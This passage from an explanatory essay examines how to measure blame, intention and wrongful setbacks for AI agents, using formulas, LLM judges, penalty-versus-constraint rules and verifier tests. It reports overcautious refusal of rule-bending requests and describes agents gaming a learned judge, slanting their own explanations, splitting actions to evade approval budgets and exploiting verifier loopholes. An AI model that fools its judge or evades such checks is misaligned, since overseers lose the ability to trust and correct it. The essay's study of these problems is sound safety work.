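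The choice of whose estimate to use for P also affects what training rewards. If P is the agent's own prediction, an agent that puts the chance of contamination at 0.01 has an expected loss of only 5 and can skip the test. Training would then favour agents that are bad at noticing risks. Using a careful agent's estimate removes that incentive, but someone has to decide how careful that agent must be. The agent's own estimate still matters for recklessness, because an agent that predicted a 0.1 chance of contamination and went ahead anyway took the risk knowingly.

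### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give blame a number. Suppose an agent did a and could have done a′, and φ is the bad outcome. The first step is to calculate how much likelier a made that outcome:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′))

The second step reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

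Here c is the cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any cost. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative action gives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost of saving Tom can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

For the flour test, δ is 0.1 and the extra cost is 40. The blame for skipping the test is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, with an N of 100, and 0.096 with an N of 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. Their formula, unlike the Hand formula, leaves out the size of the loss. With an N of 100, the blame is 0.06 whether the customer would lose 500 or 50,000, so a penalty would have to account for the size of the loss separately.

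The measure has trouble when a backup would have caused the same harm. In a well-known philosophical example, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died either way, so δ is 0 and Jones gets no blame for a death he both caused and intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because no real backup is certain. But it is awkward for a penalty, which would again penalize each firm's agent very little for replacing a clerk who would probably have lost her job anyway.

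Groups raise the same difficulty. If every fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly help, and the individual degrees of blame can add up to much less than 1. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a degree of blame close to 1, because together they could have saved the stock. To divide the group's blame among its members, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using an earlier measure of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other people who would have to act differently before this person's choice decided the outcome. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6, and each of the two Wisconsin fires gets 1/2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to combine this measure with individual blame.

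### Intention

Their definition of intention uses a thought experiment in which an outcome is fixed at the value the agent's action would give it, whatever the agent does. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent as the original action, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome.

Suppose Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, because he will inherit if Rufus dies. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant it, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella's fate were already fixed, so he doesn't intend hers. If he wanted both of them dead, fixing either death alone would still leave him a reason to plant the bomb. Under the full definition, he therefore intends every outcome in the smallest set that would remove his reason if all of them were fixed.

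Whether a harm counts as intended can depend on how the model divides events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, that person also intends his death. Similarly, if the model has separate variables for the bakery's new customers and the rival's lost ones, the agent intends only the gain, but if it has one variable for customers who move from the rival to the bakery, the agent intends the loss as well.

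Moral judgement can also enter through the choice of alternatives to compare an action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and counts the trouble of a rescue as a loss of 1. He saves George because that is worth 9 to him, while saving the other two is worth 8.5. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, he intends to save George. He also intends to save his shoes if the alternatives include rescuing Tom and Jim, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe as the "moral" action.

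All this assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities and probabilities are known. A designer knows what reward an agent was trained on, but the trained agent may value something else.

### Justification and excuse

The formulas for fault already cover some excuses. They excuse reasonable mistakes, because δ and the blame are both 0 if a careful agent would have seen no risk. A person who has an epileptic seizure had no alternative, so the seizure was not intentional. For a man forced to act at gunpoint, the result depends on whether the model includes refusing and dying as an option. If it does, he acts intentionally, but he is less to blame because he would have died if he had refused.

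Justification is harder to write as a formula. One candidate is the *doctrine of double effect*, which permits an action if the agent intends the good effects, doesn't intend the bad ones as an end or as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. Kleiman-Weiner and other colleagues had already built a model along these lines and compared it with people's judgements of many moral dilemmas. But the doctrine has the same problem with variables. If Joe had to shoot Nancy to stop her from killing him, whether he intended her death may depend on whether the model has separate variables for stopping Nancy and for killing her.

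The more usual approach is a rule with exceptions. For example, entering a house is wrong unless the owner agrees, or the house is on fire and the owner's dog is inside, or the police have a warrant. A program can check such a list easily. Writing a complete one is another matter, as an attempt to specify justified paternalism shows. London and Heidari describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off it. They hold that the friend is justified if:

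- she knows what he would choose if he were well informed and thinking about his own goals;
- he is ignorant of a fact that would lead him to choose it;
- she can't tell him in time;
- the burden on him doesn't outweigh what he would otherwise miss.

Stopping the whole train or injuring him would fail the last test. London and Heidari then give the example of software that stops a drunk person from sending messages he would regret. He may know every relevant fact and not care until morning. The software is acceptable, they explain, because he installed it himself while sober, a reason that isn't on the list.

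A designer could add that exception, but the next case might need a different one. People recognise exceptions by asking what a rule is for, which they can do even in situations the rule's author never imagined. Many exceptions also contain words such as "outweigh" or "reasonable", and applying them takes the kind of judgement the list was supposed to replace. The agent also needs a policy for cases that aren't on the list. If it treats them all as wrong, it will leave the dog in the fire when the designer hasn't listed fires as an exception. If it may act on any good reason, training will reward it for finding reasons. A trained model could judge the unlisted cases, but designers would need separate evidence that it was reliable.

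### Three senses of "cannot be computed"

With a finite model, none of these formulas is uncomputable in the mathematician's strict sense of a problem that no program can solve. When people say that nobody can compute wrongfulness, they may mean that there is no agreed definition, that the definition is clear but the information is missing, or that the calculation would take too long. The obstacles differ from one element to another:

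| Element | No agreed definition | Missing information | Too much calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a setback | which baseline to use | what would have happened otherwise | in large models |
| Right | which entitlements count | entitlements nobody recorded | rarely |
| Consent | where persuasion becomes manipulation | whether the person understood | with many features |
| Negligence | how careful an agent must be | probabilities and losses | rarely |
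| Intention | which variables and alternatives to include | what the agent values | in large models |
| Justification and excuse | which exceptions exist | what the agent could have known | rarely |

The last column is the least worrying. Checking whether an action was part of the cause of an outcome, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, belongs to a class of problems believed to be even harder than the notoriously slow NP-complete problems. The program may have to search through sets of variables, and 30 variables have about a billion subsets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that checking intention is as hard. But few outcomes usually matter to an agent, and if no more than three of the 30 do, there are only 4,525 sets to check. The degree of blame is much quicker to calculate, since the time grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible, though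 that number can reach about a billion with just 30 unknown yes-or-no facts.

Zhang and colleagues face a similar explosion, since in the worst case their agent has to plan for every subset of the relevant features. The switch example has four relevant features and so 16 subsets, but a shortcut eliminates 11 of them.

Better records would help with the middle column. A log could show what the agent predicted, and a register could show who owns the notebooks. But some of the information will never exist, such as how the same patient would have done under the other treatment.

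Faster computers and better records would not help with the first column. Two designers who disagree about whether bakers have a right to their regular customers will write different programs, and both may run perfectly. For rights, a designer can at least start from property, contracts and passwords, on which people mostly agree. Justification has no similar list to start from, so even with a complete record of what Joe and Nancy did, a designer would still have to decide how much force a threatened person may use.

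## Can a trained model judge whether a setback is wrongful?

Most people can say whether Joe used too much force against Nancy without a formula. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people argue about such cases, so a designer could use a model to judge them instead of writing definitions.

Before the bakery's agent acts, a second model, the *judge*, would read a description of the proposed action, the relevant records and a standard to apply, and return a score w between 0 and 1 for how likely the action is to wrong somebody. Multiplying that person's loss by w gives an expected wrongful setback. Suppose the judge gives 0.98 to disabling the rival's ordering account and 0.03 to winning its customers. The rival loses 100 in each case, so the impact terms are 98 and 3. If both actions earn 120 and λ is 2, the agent receives −76 for sabotage and 114 for competing.

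To give such scores, the judge needs to understand general concepts and know the facts of the case. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists what the victim must show in a negligence claim: that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm that a court can redress. A model can learn from text how people usually apply words like "duty" and "reasonable", but training can't tell it that the account whose password the agent has just changed belongs to the rival. To assess consent, the judge needs to know what the café's owner read before she clicked "agree", and whether she could easily have refused. To assess intent, it needs a record of what the agent predicted and which alternatives the agent passed over. So a trained model may help where designers have no agreed definition, but it can't supply missing facts. If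 the agent writes the description, it also chooses which facts the judge sees.

### How closely models match people

Early tests measured whether models could predict people's moral verdicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and smaller models showed some promise on one such test, the ETHICS benchmark of 2020. In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce the verdicts for their MACHIAVELLI benchmark, whose 134 text-adventure games contain over half a million scenes, too many for people to label. GPT-4 marked violations such as deception, theft, trespass and broken promises, and recorded losses to other characters' well-being separately. This separation is close to the distinction between a wrong and a setback. On most categories, GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' own reference labels better than a typical paid annotator's did. That result may not carry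 over to purchasing records, which lack the details stories tend to give about who owns what and why people act.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, came closer to the law by using language models to repeat published experiments on people. In the negligence experiment, 99 people had read about accidents that somebody could have prevented by taking a precaution. The cases differed in how many people normally take the precaution (10% or 90%) and whether it was worth its cost. Arbel gave the same cases to seven models, each playing 99 invented people, and collected every answer in a fresh session so that the model couldn't adjust it to match earlier ones.

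In the consent experiment, a customer buys something only for the reward points and plans to give the item away. A shop assistant lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. Eight models rated how far the customer had consented.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra negligence if the precaution is common (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Extra negligence if the precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 | 4.41 |
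| Consent after a lie about the product (1 to 7) | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after a lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

The models' judgments shifted in the same directions as people's. Common practice affected them more than cost did, as it does with people, although the Hand formula ignores common practice. The models also rated consent higher after the lie about the points, even though they rated that lie as mattering more to the customer. Arbel takes this as evidence that the models learned how ordinary people judge, and did not merely memorise legal doctrine.

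The sizes differ, though, and a penalty depends on them. If a designer treated any rating above 4 as valid consent, the people's average after the lie about the points would pass, but the models' average would fail. For the café's owner and her page of new terms, that is probably an error on the safe side. The weight the models give to common practice is more worrying. If every manager in town pays the mill two months late, such a model would be lenient toward an agent that did the same.

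The prompt's wording also affected the models' judgments. Arbel kept the accidents the same but removed the description of the invented person, so the models answered as ordinary assistants. The effect of cost then rose from 4.41 to 6.75, while the effect of common practice fell from 9.71 to 8.50.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for amounts instead of ratings. They put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times, without any reasoning. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but some of the typical values were far apart:

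| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

Patel and colleagues describe the models as leaning towards governments and, less clearly, towards companies. If they are right, this would be a bad bias in a judge that scores a company's purchasing agent. But they used short questions without context, and a judge with a full case file might do better.

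### Rules and exceptions

A judge also has to recognise when breaking a rule is justified. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on invented requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without legitimate authority. The models refused 75% of the time, even when their answers discussed why the rule might not bind the user. This is only indirect evidence of how they would score someone else's action, since a model that refuses to help break a rule might still recognise that another person was justified in breaking it. But a designer would have to test the scores separately, because a judge with the same habit would treat too many justified acts as wrongs.

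Added context can instead push models towards breaking a moral rule. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details about consequences, emotions or relationships to moral dilemmas and measured how far each model's choice moved. In 21 of the 24 combinations of rule and context with enough cases to test, the added details on average shifted choices significantly towards breaking the rule. On the study's scale, the shift was about 0.13 for promises with all three kinds of context, but close to 0 for cheating.

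Some of this shift is appropriate, because context like a fire does justify the break-in. But we can't tell from the shift alone whether a model responded to a good reason or just to a sympathetic story. The difference matters a great deal for a judge, because the agent may be able to supply the story.

### Agreement as the standard

Matching people's verdicts is only one possible goal for a judge. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should do what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working that out in full is usually too expensive, so they recommend cheaper approximations, ranging from simple rules to a simulated negotiation. One formal version measures the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by multiplying everyone's gains:

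benefit(x) = Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · … · Δu_N(x)

Here Δuᵢ is how much better off person i is than without any agreement. The product makes sense only if nobody loses, since two losses of 20 would multiply to a benefit of 400. The system picks the method m with the highest expected benefit minus cost. Suppose a rule achieves a benefit of 50 at a cost of 1, and a simulated negotiation achieves 55 at a cost of 10. The system would pick the rule, which scores 49 to the negotiation's 45. If the benefits were ten times larger, it would pick the negotiation, which would score 540 to the rule's 499.

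In the bakery case, the result depends on whether the parties negotiate about this week's customers or about a general rule. The rival stands to lose 100 if she gives up this week's customers, so she refuses. But both parties may accept a general rule that allows price competition, because each might be the cheaper baker next year and both buy from suppliers who compete. Neither would accept a rule that allowed sabotage, so bargaining over rules can separate competition from sabotage without a list of rights. A rival who knows she will always be the less efficient baker would still refuse the competition rule, unless the simulation excludes that knowledge.

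Levine and her co-authors tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. Following the usual rule was correct in the 120 easy cases, but in the 120 hard ones, breaking it would have benefited everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and much worse on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Models that first chose between the two methods wrote an intermediate amount and stayed fairly accurate.

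These results show that models can apply the standard when prompted. They are not evidence that the standard is right, because Levine and her co-authors wrote the cases and used contractualism to decide the correct answers. The hard cases also require predicting whether someone would consent, because nobody has actually done so. An agent that would benefit from using the file has an incentive to predict that the file's owner would say yes, which is a good reason to have a separate judge make the prediction.

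### Law as the standard

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues instead for designing AI agents to obey human laws. The agent should refuse an illegal act even if it would serve the person it works for. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, they model this on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, so that their employers can't profit by passing harm on to others. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan go further and want proof that an agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before anyone entrusts it with government power.

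The standards of agreement and legality can give different results. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party to which all the affected neighbours have agreed. The party would be acceptable under the agreement standard but not under a strict legal one. If the town had no such ban, the bakery's night-time mixer could meet the legal standard but fail the agreement one.

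Legality is a standard that outsiders can look up, but it may not cover what software can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. For example, a clerk can phone a mill to ask the price of flour without bothering anyone, but an agent that phones every ten seconds blocks the line. The paper adds that legal ideas such as intent don't transfer straightforwardly to AI systems.

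An earlier forum version, *Law-Following AI 1*, covers only a defined set of laws. A critic accepted that this removes some of the problems, but objected that if a law is obviously good in all circumstances, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. That objection is weaker for an impact penalty, which guards against the possibility that the agent has learned the wrong preferences.

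### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude, asks the model to weigh the size of a setback, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it would affect. It also asks Claude to weigh factors that bear on wrongfulness, such as how directly Claude would be responsible and whether the people at risk have consented. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, the document assigns no fixed weights and relies on the model's judgment.

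OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its versions from late 2025, puts more emphasis on authority. The model follows instructions in a ranked order within fixed limits, including rules against helping with illicit behaviour and rules protecting privacy. When it acts as an agent, it should stay within the scope agreed with its user and keep side effects under control. That suits an agent working on its user's own files, but a rival bakery has no say in that scope, so its protection has to come from the fixed limits.

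A designer could give either document to a judge, but preferably one that the agent was not trained on. Otherwise, the judge and the agent would share the document's omissions.

### People disagree

Agreement with most people doesn't make a verdict correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes criticism of Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgments. Those people came from a narrow range of backgrounds, yet Delphi's makers presented it as both a summary of those people's views and a future source of moral judgment. Patel and colleagues found a similar slant in current models, whose answers were somewhat closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates. The differences were modest but all appeared in every family of models.

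One response to disagreement is to weight each loss by the share of people who think the action is wrongful. If 60% of people think an action wrongs the rival, the judge could return 0.6, and a loss of 100 would count as 60. Models seem poorly suited to this at present. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Takemoto in which larger models' preferences about whom a driverless car should spare matched the majority's, but were close to certain even where people were divided. A judge with the same bias could turn 60% into 95% and count the loss as 95, or turn 40% into 5% and count it as 5.

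A panel of models would not work like a jury either. If three judges each err in 10% of cases, their majority verdict is wrong in only 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 10% when they all err in the same cases. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers varied much less than people's on most questions, and nearly all the models gave the landlord's notice as 24 hours. Agreement among 26 models may therefore provide little more evidence than one model's answer.

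Courts function even though human judges disagree and have biases, so a defender of learned judgment could fairly argue that the same flaws don't disqualify a trained model. But courts hear appeals and give reasons that others can challenge. Defendants also can't try thousands of slightly different acts on the same judge before choosing one, as an AI could with a trained model.

### Training against the judge

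An agent in training can try many plans, so it may find a wrongful one that the judge misses. Suppose the judge catches 95% of wrongful plans and misses the other 5% at random. If the agent tries 50 different wrongful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Training then makes that plan more likely, because it earns nearly the full reward. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, does little to help, because the judge's score for that plan is close to 0.

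Real errors are unlikely to be random, which can make things worse. If the judge is weak on one kind of case, such as sabotage that looks like routine maintenance, the agent can exploit that weakness repeatedly once it finds it. The agent may also be able to lower its score without improving its plan. The study of context suggests that a paragraph about consequences or personal relationships can change a model's verdict, and Arbel's results changed with the description of who was judging. An agent that writes its own explanations could learn to include whatever lowers its score, without intending to deceive anyone.

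Designers can make it harder for an agent to fool the judge by basing the description on system logs instead of the agent's account, adding each newly discovered trick to the judge's training data, and keeping a second judge out of training to check the results. Even then, the judge's average accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases an agent will seek out. The risk is lower if the judge only screens plans after the agent has been trained, but much of it returns if the agent can keep revising a rejected plan.

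### What the agent expected

Whether an agent was reckless depends on what it expected to happen, and an observer who sees only behaviour can't work that out exactly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much harm an agent expects to do, if we assume that its predictions match the real effects of each action. They use counterfactual harm with only two outcomes, good and bad. Suppose a person does well with probability p₀ under the default action and p under the agent's action. Then

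max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p)

An action harms a person who would have done well under the default but does badly under the action. The number of people harmed can't exceed the number who would do well under the default or the number who would do badly under the action, so the smaller of the two is the upper limit. If fewer people would do well under the action than under the default, at least the difference must be harmed, and this is the lower limit.

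The limits printed in the paper, max(0, p + p₀ − 1) and min(p, p₀), instead apply to the chance that the person does well under both the action and the default. If the default always turned out well and the action always turned out badly, harm would be certain, but the printed upper limit would be 0. The corrected limits follow from the event treated as harm in the paper's proof.

For treatment 2, with 80% recovery against 50% without treatment, the expected harm is between 0 and 0.2, the same range as before. Suppose the rival has a good week 90% of the time if the bakery's agent leaves it alone. An action that reduces this to 85% has an expected harm between 0.05 and 0.15, while sabotage that reduces it to 10% has an expected harm between 0.8 and 0.9. An observer can therefore be sure that the saboteur expected serious harm, but in the milder case the expected harm could be up to three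 times the minimum.

Even these ranges assume that the observer knows what the agent counts as a good outcome. Training may have taught it a *proxy*, a goal that tended to go along with the intended one. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can't use the agent's behaviour to rule out any preference between actions in a new situation without some assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal. In their medical example, an observer who knows the agent's goal can be sure that it rates one treatment at most 0.4 below another, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. If the observer knows only that the proxy agrees with at least 90% of good outcomes, that limit rises to 0.64.

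A model can judge negligence by what a careful agent would have expected, but to judge recklessness or intention it needs to know what the agent itself expected or intended. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of that if training has rewarded it for sounding innocent.

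## How could size and wrongfulness be combined in one rule?

A designer may have a measure of loss and a judge that estimates how likely an action is to wrong somebody, but still has to decide how much each counts. Let s be the rival's setback and w the judge's estimate of the chance that the action wrongs the rival. For the bakery's four actions, s is 100, 100, 0 and 0. If the judge makes no mistakes, w is 0, 1, 1 and 0.

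### Four rules

The *product* rule sets the penalty at s × w. The *sum* rule sets it at 0.1s + 50w. The *ban* forbids any action that wrongs somebody and penalizes every other action by 0.1s. The *approval* rule is the ban plus a requirement that the agent ask a person before causing any setback above 50. The weights and the threshold are invented. The agent subtracts the penalty from its reward as if λ were 1.

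| Action | s | w | Product | Sum | Ban | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) win customers through lower costs | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10, if a person agrees |
| (b) disable the rival's ordering account | 100 | 1 | 100 | 60 | forbidden | forbidden |
| (c) read the rival's private order book | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | forbidden | forbidden |
| (d) buy flour at the market price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

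The product rule counts wrongful setbacks alone, so reading the order book and lawfully closing 400 bakeries still cost the agent nothing.

The sum rule penalises both size and wrongfulness. Closing the 400 bakeries, which sets their owners back by 40,000, now carries a penalty of 4,000. No single weight could allow the bus company's new route but prevent it from puncturing taxi tyres, and two weights can. The route adds 10 to the company's profit and sets the taxi drivers back by 30, so it scores 10 − 3 = 7. The punctures also add 10 and set the drivers back by 15, but they are a wrong, so they score 10 − 1.5 − 50 = −41.5.

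The sum rule also gives some odd results. The penalty for sabotage is only 10 more than the penalty for spying, and a lawful loss of 600 gets the same penalty as sabotage that loses the rival 100. Adding a term for the product of size and wrongfulness would help. If the penalty is 0.1s + 50w + 0.9sw, the four actions get penalties of 10, 150, 50 and 0. Each unit of wrongful loss then adds 1 to the penalty, while each unit of lawful loss adds 0.1.

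The designer also has to decide what counts as one wrong. An agent that copies the whole order book in a single action is penalized 50, but one that reads 200 pages one at a time might be penalized 10,000 for the same intrusion. A ban doesn't have this problem, because a single wrong is enough to forbid the action.

### Why a reward can outbid a penalty

If competing and sabotage both earn the bakery 120, the sum rule gives competing a score of 110 and sabotage a score of 60, so the agent competes. But if sabotage would earn 200, because the rival's regular customers would all need bread at once, it scores 140 and the agent disables the account. Raising the weight on wrongs from 50 to 100 lowers that score to 90, but the agent would still choose sabotage if it earned 300.

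This is the difference between a penalty and a *constraint*. A penalty puts a price on wrongs, and a large enough reward can pay it. With a constraint, the agent maximises its reward among the permitted actions only:

maximise R(x) − 0.1 · s(x), subject to w(x) ≤ ε

Here x is an action, R is its task reward and ε (epsilon) is the largest chance of a wrong that the designer will tolerate. The constraint excludes sabotage whether it earns 200 or 2 million. This matters most when the task reward is faulty, since an error that overstates the bakery's profit tenfold could make the reward exceed the penalty but wouldn't affect the constraint.

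Constraints are also easier to specify than penalty weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, points out that a penalty weight has no natural starting value, because it converts between quantities that may have different units. Weights rarely transfer from one problem to another, and the designer has to choose several of them together. With a constraint, the designer specifies the wanted result directly. A penalty of 50 per wrong might restrain a village bakery but would have little effect on a chain that earns millions, whereas "wrong nobody" would require the same of both.

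The paper adds that constraints can select some compromises that no weighted sum would. Suppose one plan earns the bakery 120 and costs the rival 100, a second earns 50 and costs 50, and a third earns 10 and costs nothing. If the agent scores each plan by subtracting the rival's loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the bakery's earnings, it prefers the first plan at any weight below 1.1 and the third at any weight above that. It never picks the second plan, but it would if the designer instead limited the rival's loss to 50.

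But some methods of constrained training only enforce a limit on average. They raise a penalty weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lower it once the agent is back within it. An agent allowed an average of one wrong per hundred actions could then use that allowance for the sabotage that benefits it most. Ruling out sabotage altogether requires checking individual actions and blocking any that would be sabotage.

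A ban can also leave the agent with no permitted option. Suppose the bakery has promised its last ten sacks of flour to each of two cafés. Delivering them to one café breaks the promise to the other, and delivering to neither breaks both. The sum rule adds a penalty of 50 for one broken promise and 100 for two, plus a tenth of the losses, so it still gives the agent a reason to deliver. A designer who uses a ban needs to add a rule for such conflicts.

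### A 5% chance of wrongdoing

Now suppose the judge thinks there is a 5% chance that winning the rival's customers is wrongful, perhaps because some of them have contracts to buy only from the rival. The effect depends on the rule:

| Rule | Charge for (a) if w = 0 | Charge for (a) if w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 12.5 |
| Ban, ε = 1% | 10 | forbidden |
| Ban, ε = 10% | 10 | 10 |
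| Approval, ε = 10% | 10, if a person agrees | 10, if a person agrees |

Under the product and sum rules, the doubt adds a small penalty and the agent keeps competing. Under the ban, the doubt either has no effect or stops the bakery from competing at all, depending on ε. Setting ε to 0 wouldn't work, because a judge will hardly ever be completely certain that an action is innocent, so even buying flour might be banned.

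If a designer tries to imitate a ban by making the penalty for a wrong large enough to deter any plausible sabotage, the penalty will also deter honest conduct that the judge isn't quite sure about. For example, if the weight on w is 10,000, a 5% doubt about whether competing is wrongful adds 500 to the penalty, and the agent stops competing.

The approval rule gives the same result at 5%, since competing sets the rival back by 100 and the agent had to ask anyway. The doubt could still affect the answer if the agent reports it. The designer could also send every doubtful action to a person, for example whenever w is between 1% and 50%. Here, the person might tell the agent to check the contracts first.

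Small chances add up when the agent repeats an action. If it makes 20 such moves and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongful, the chance of at least one wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A limit of 10% per action would allow all 20. A limit of 10% for the whole series would allow only two, because a third raises the total chance to about 14%. If the judge is instead unsure about a principle that applies to every move, such as whether bakers have a right to their regular customers, the chance of any wrong stays at 5% however often the agent competes, but it is a 5% chance that all 20 moves are wrongful.

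### A harm specification as a constraint

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around constraints. A *world model* predicts the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves or estimates how well the system meets the specification. Formally, the specification scores the system between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies only if its score is in a permitted range. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is one way to handle the 5% case.

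The score has a deliberate limit, so a system can satisfy the specification completely and then has no reason to keep optimising it. But an agent penalised 0.1 per unit of loss can always lower its penalty by reducing someone's loss further, even if that means interfering with other people.

They suggest defining harm much as Beckers and colleagues do: an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default utility and an alternative would have left them better off. Suppose the default is the rival's takings in a normal week. Honest competition then causes harm, because the rival falls below the default and would have done better if the agent had only bought flour. Reading the order book causes no harm, because the rival's takings stay the same. A strict limit on the probability of harm would therefore forbid competition and allow spying. The definition also ignores size, so losing a penny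 counts as harm just as losing the whole business does.

So turning a measure of loss into a constraint prevents the reward from outweighing it, but the measure still doesn't detect wrongs. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and allow a system to have several specifications. A designer could set the default at what the rival is entitled to, which would allow competition, and add a permission list to protect the order book. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks its rules. A similar ranking could help with the two cafés if one promise mattered more than the other.

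A guarantee of this kind also depends on the world model. If the model has up to an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports only (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that is about 37% after 1,000 steps.

### Approval with a running total

Under the approval rule, an agent can still avoid asking by splitting a large loss into smaller ones. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, partly closes this loophole with an idea from insurance. Each action that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment or an email, incurs a *toll*. The toll is the action's extra risk of loss compared with a safe default that a contract fixes in advance. For an email, the default might be saving a draft. The agent starts with a budget, and an action goes ahead only if a cautious estimate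 of its toll fits within what is left. Otherwise, the system blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person.

If the budget is 50 and each action has a toll of 20, the agent can act twice, but a third action needs approval because only 10 remains. Chen proves that the true tolls of the actions carried out stay within the budget as long as the estimates are high enough. The total covers only one defined unit, such as a company's payments over a set period. An agent could still avoid the limit by opening a new session or working through another agent, unless the contract counts their tolls together.

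The toll measures only loss, so competition and sabotage that carry the same risk of loss have the same toll. Reading the order book changes nothing outside the agent, so it has no toll. A designer would need a ban on wrongs as well as the budget.

### What tests of software agents count

Recent tests on software agents mostly count changes nobody requested and actions nobody approved. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) examined tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as payments and music, and WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow. In both, a program called a *verifier* decides whether the agent completed its task, and developers also use such verdicts as rewards in training. Abrich edited correct runs by hand and inspected the stored data to see what each edit had done.

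The verifiers were much better at spotting unfinished work than extra changes. They rejected 252 of 261 runs in which Abrich had left something out or changed a value, and the other nine were harmless because the missing value was already the default. In AppWorld, Abrich repeated the last change in 48 tasks. Six of the runs that passed, from two kinds of task, had a confirmed extra effect. They either sent a colleague the same request for money twice or added the same song to a queue twice. In WorkArena, the verifier passed all 36 usable runs that filled in an extra form field, although another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result.

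Some of these gaps are easy to close. A check on the number of new payment requests or songs caught all six duplicates and still passed every correct run. Running WorkArena's verifier after every field, instead of once at the end, caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first, but still missed all eight that filled a text or reference field last.

At least three published training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes three versions of the payment task. Their formulas give a run with the duplicate the same reward as the correct run, so training neither encourages nor discourages the duplicate. Agents repeated the call in 29 of 249 older runs that created a payment request, though all 29 failed their tasks. Abrich didn't train an agent and chose the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents would exploit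 them.

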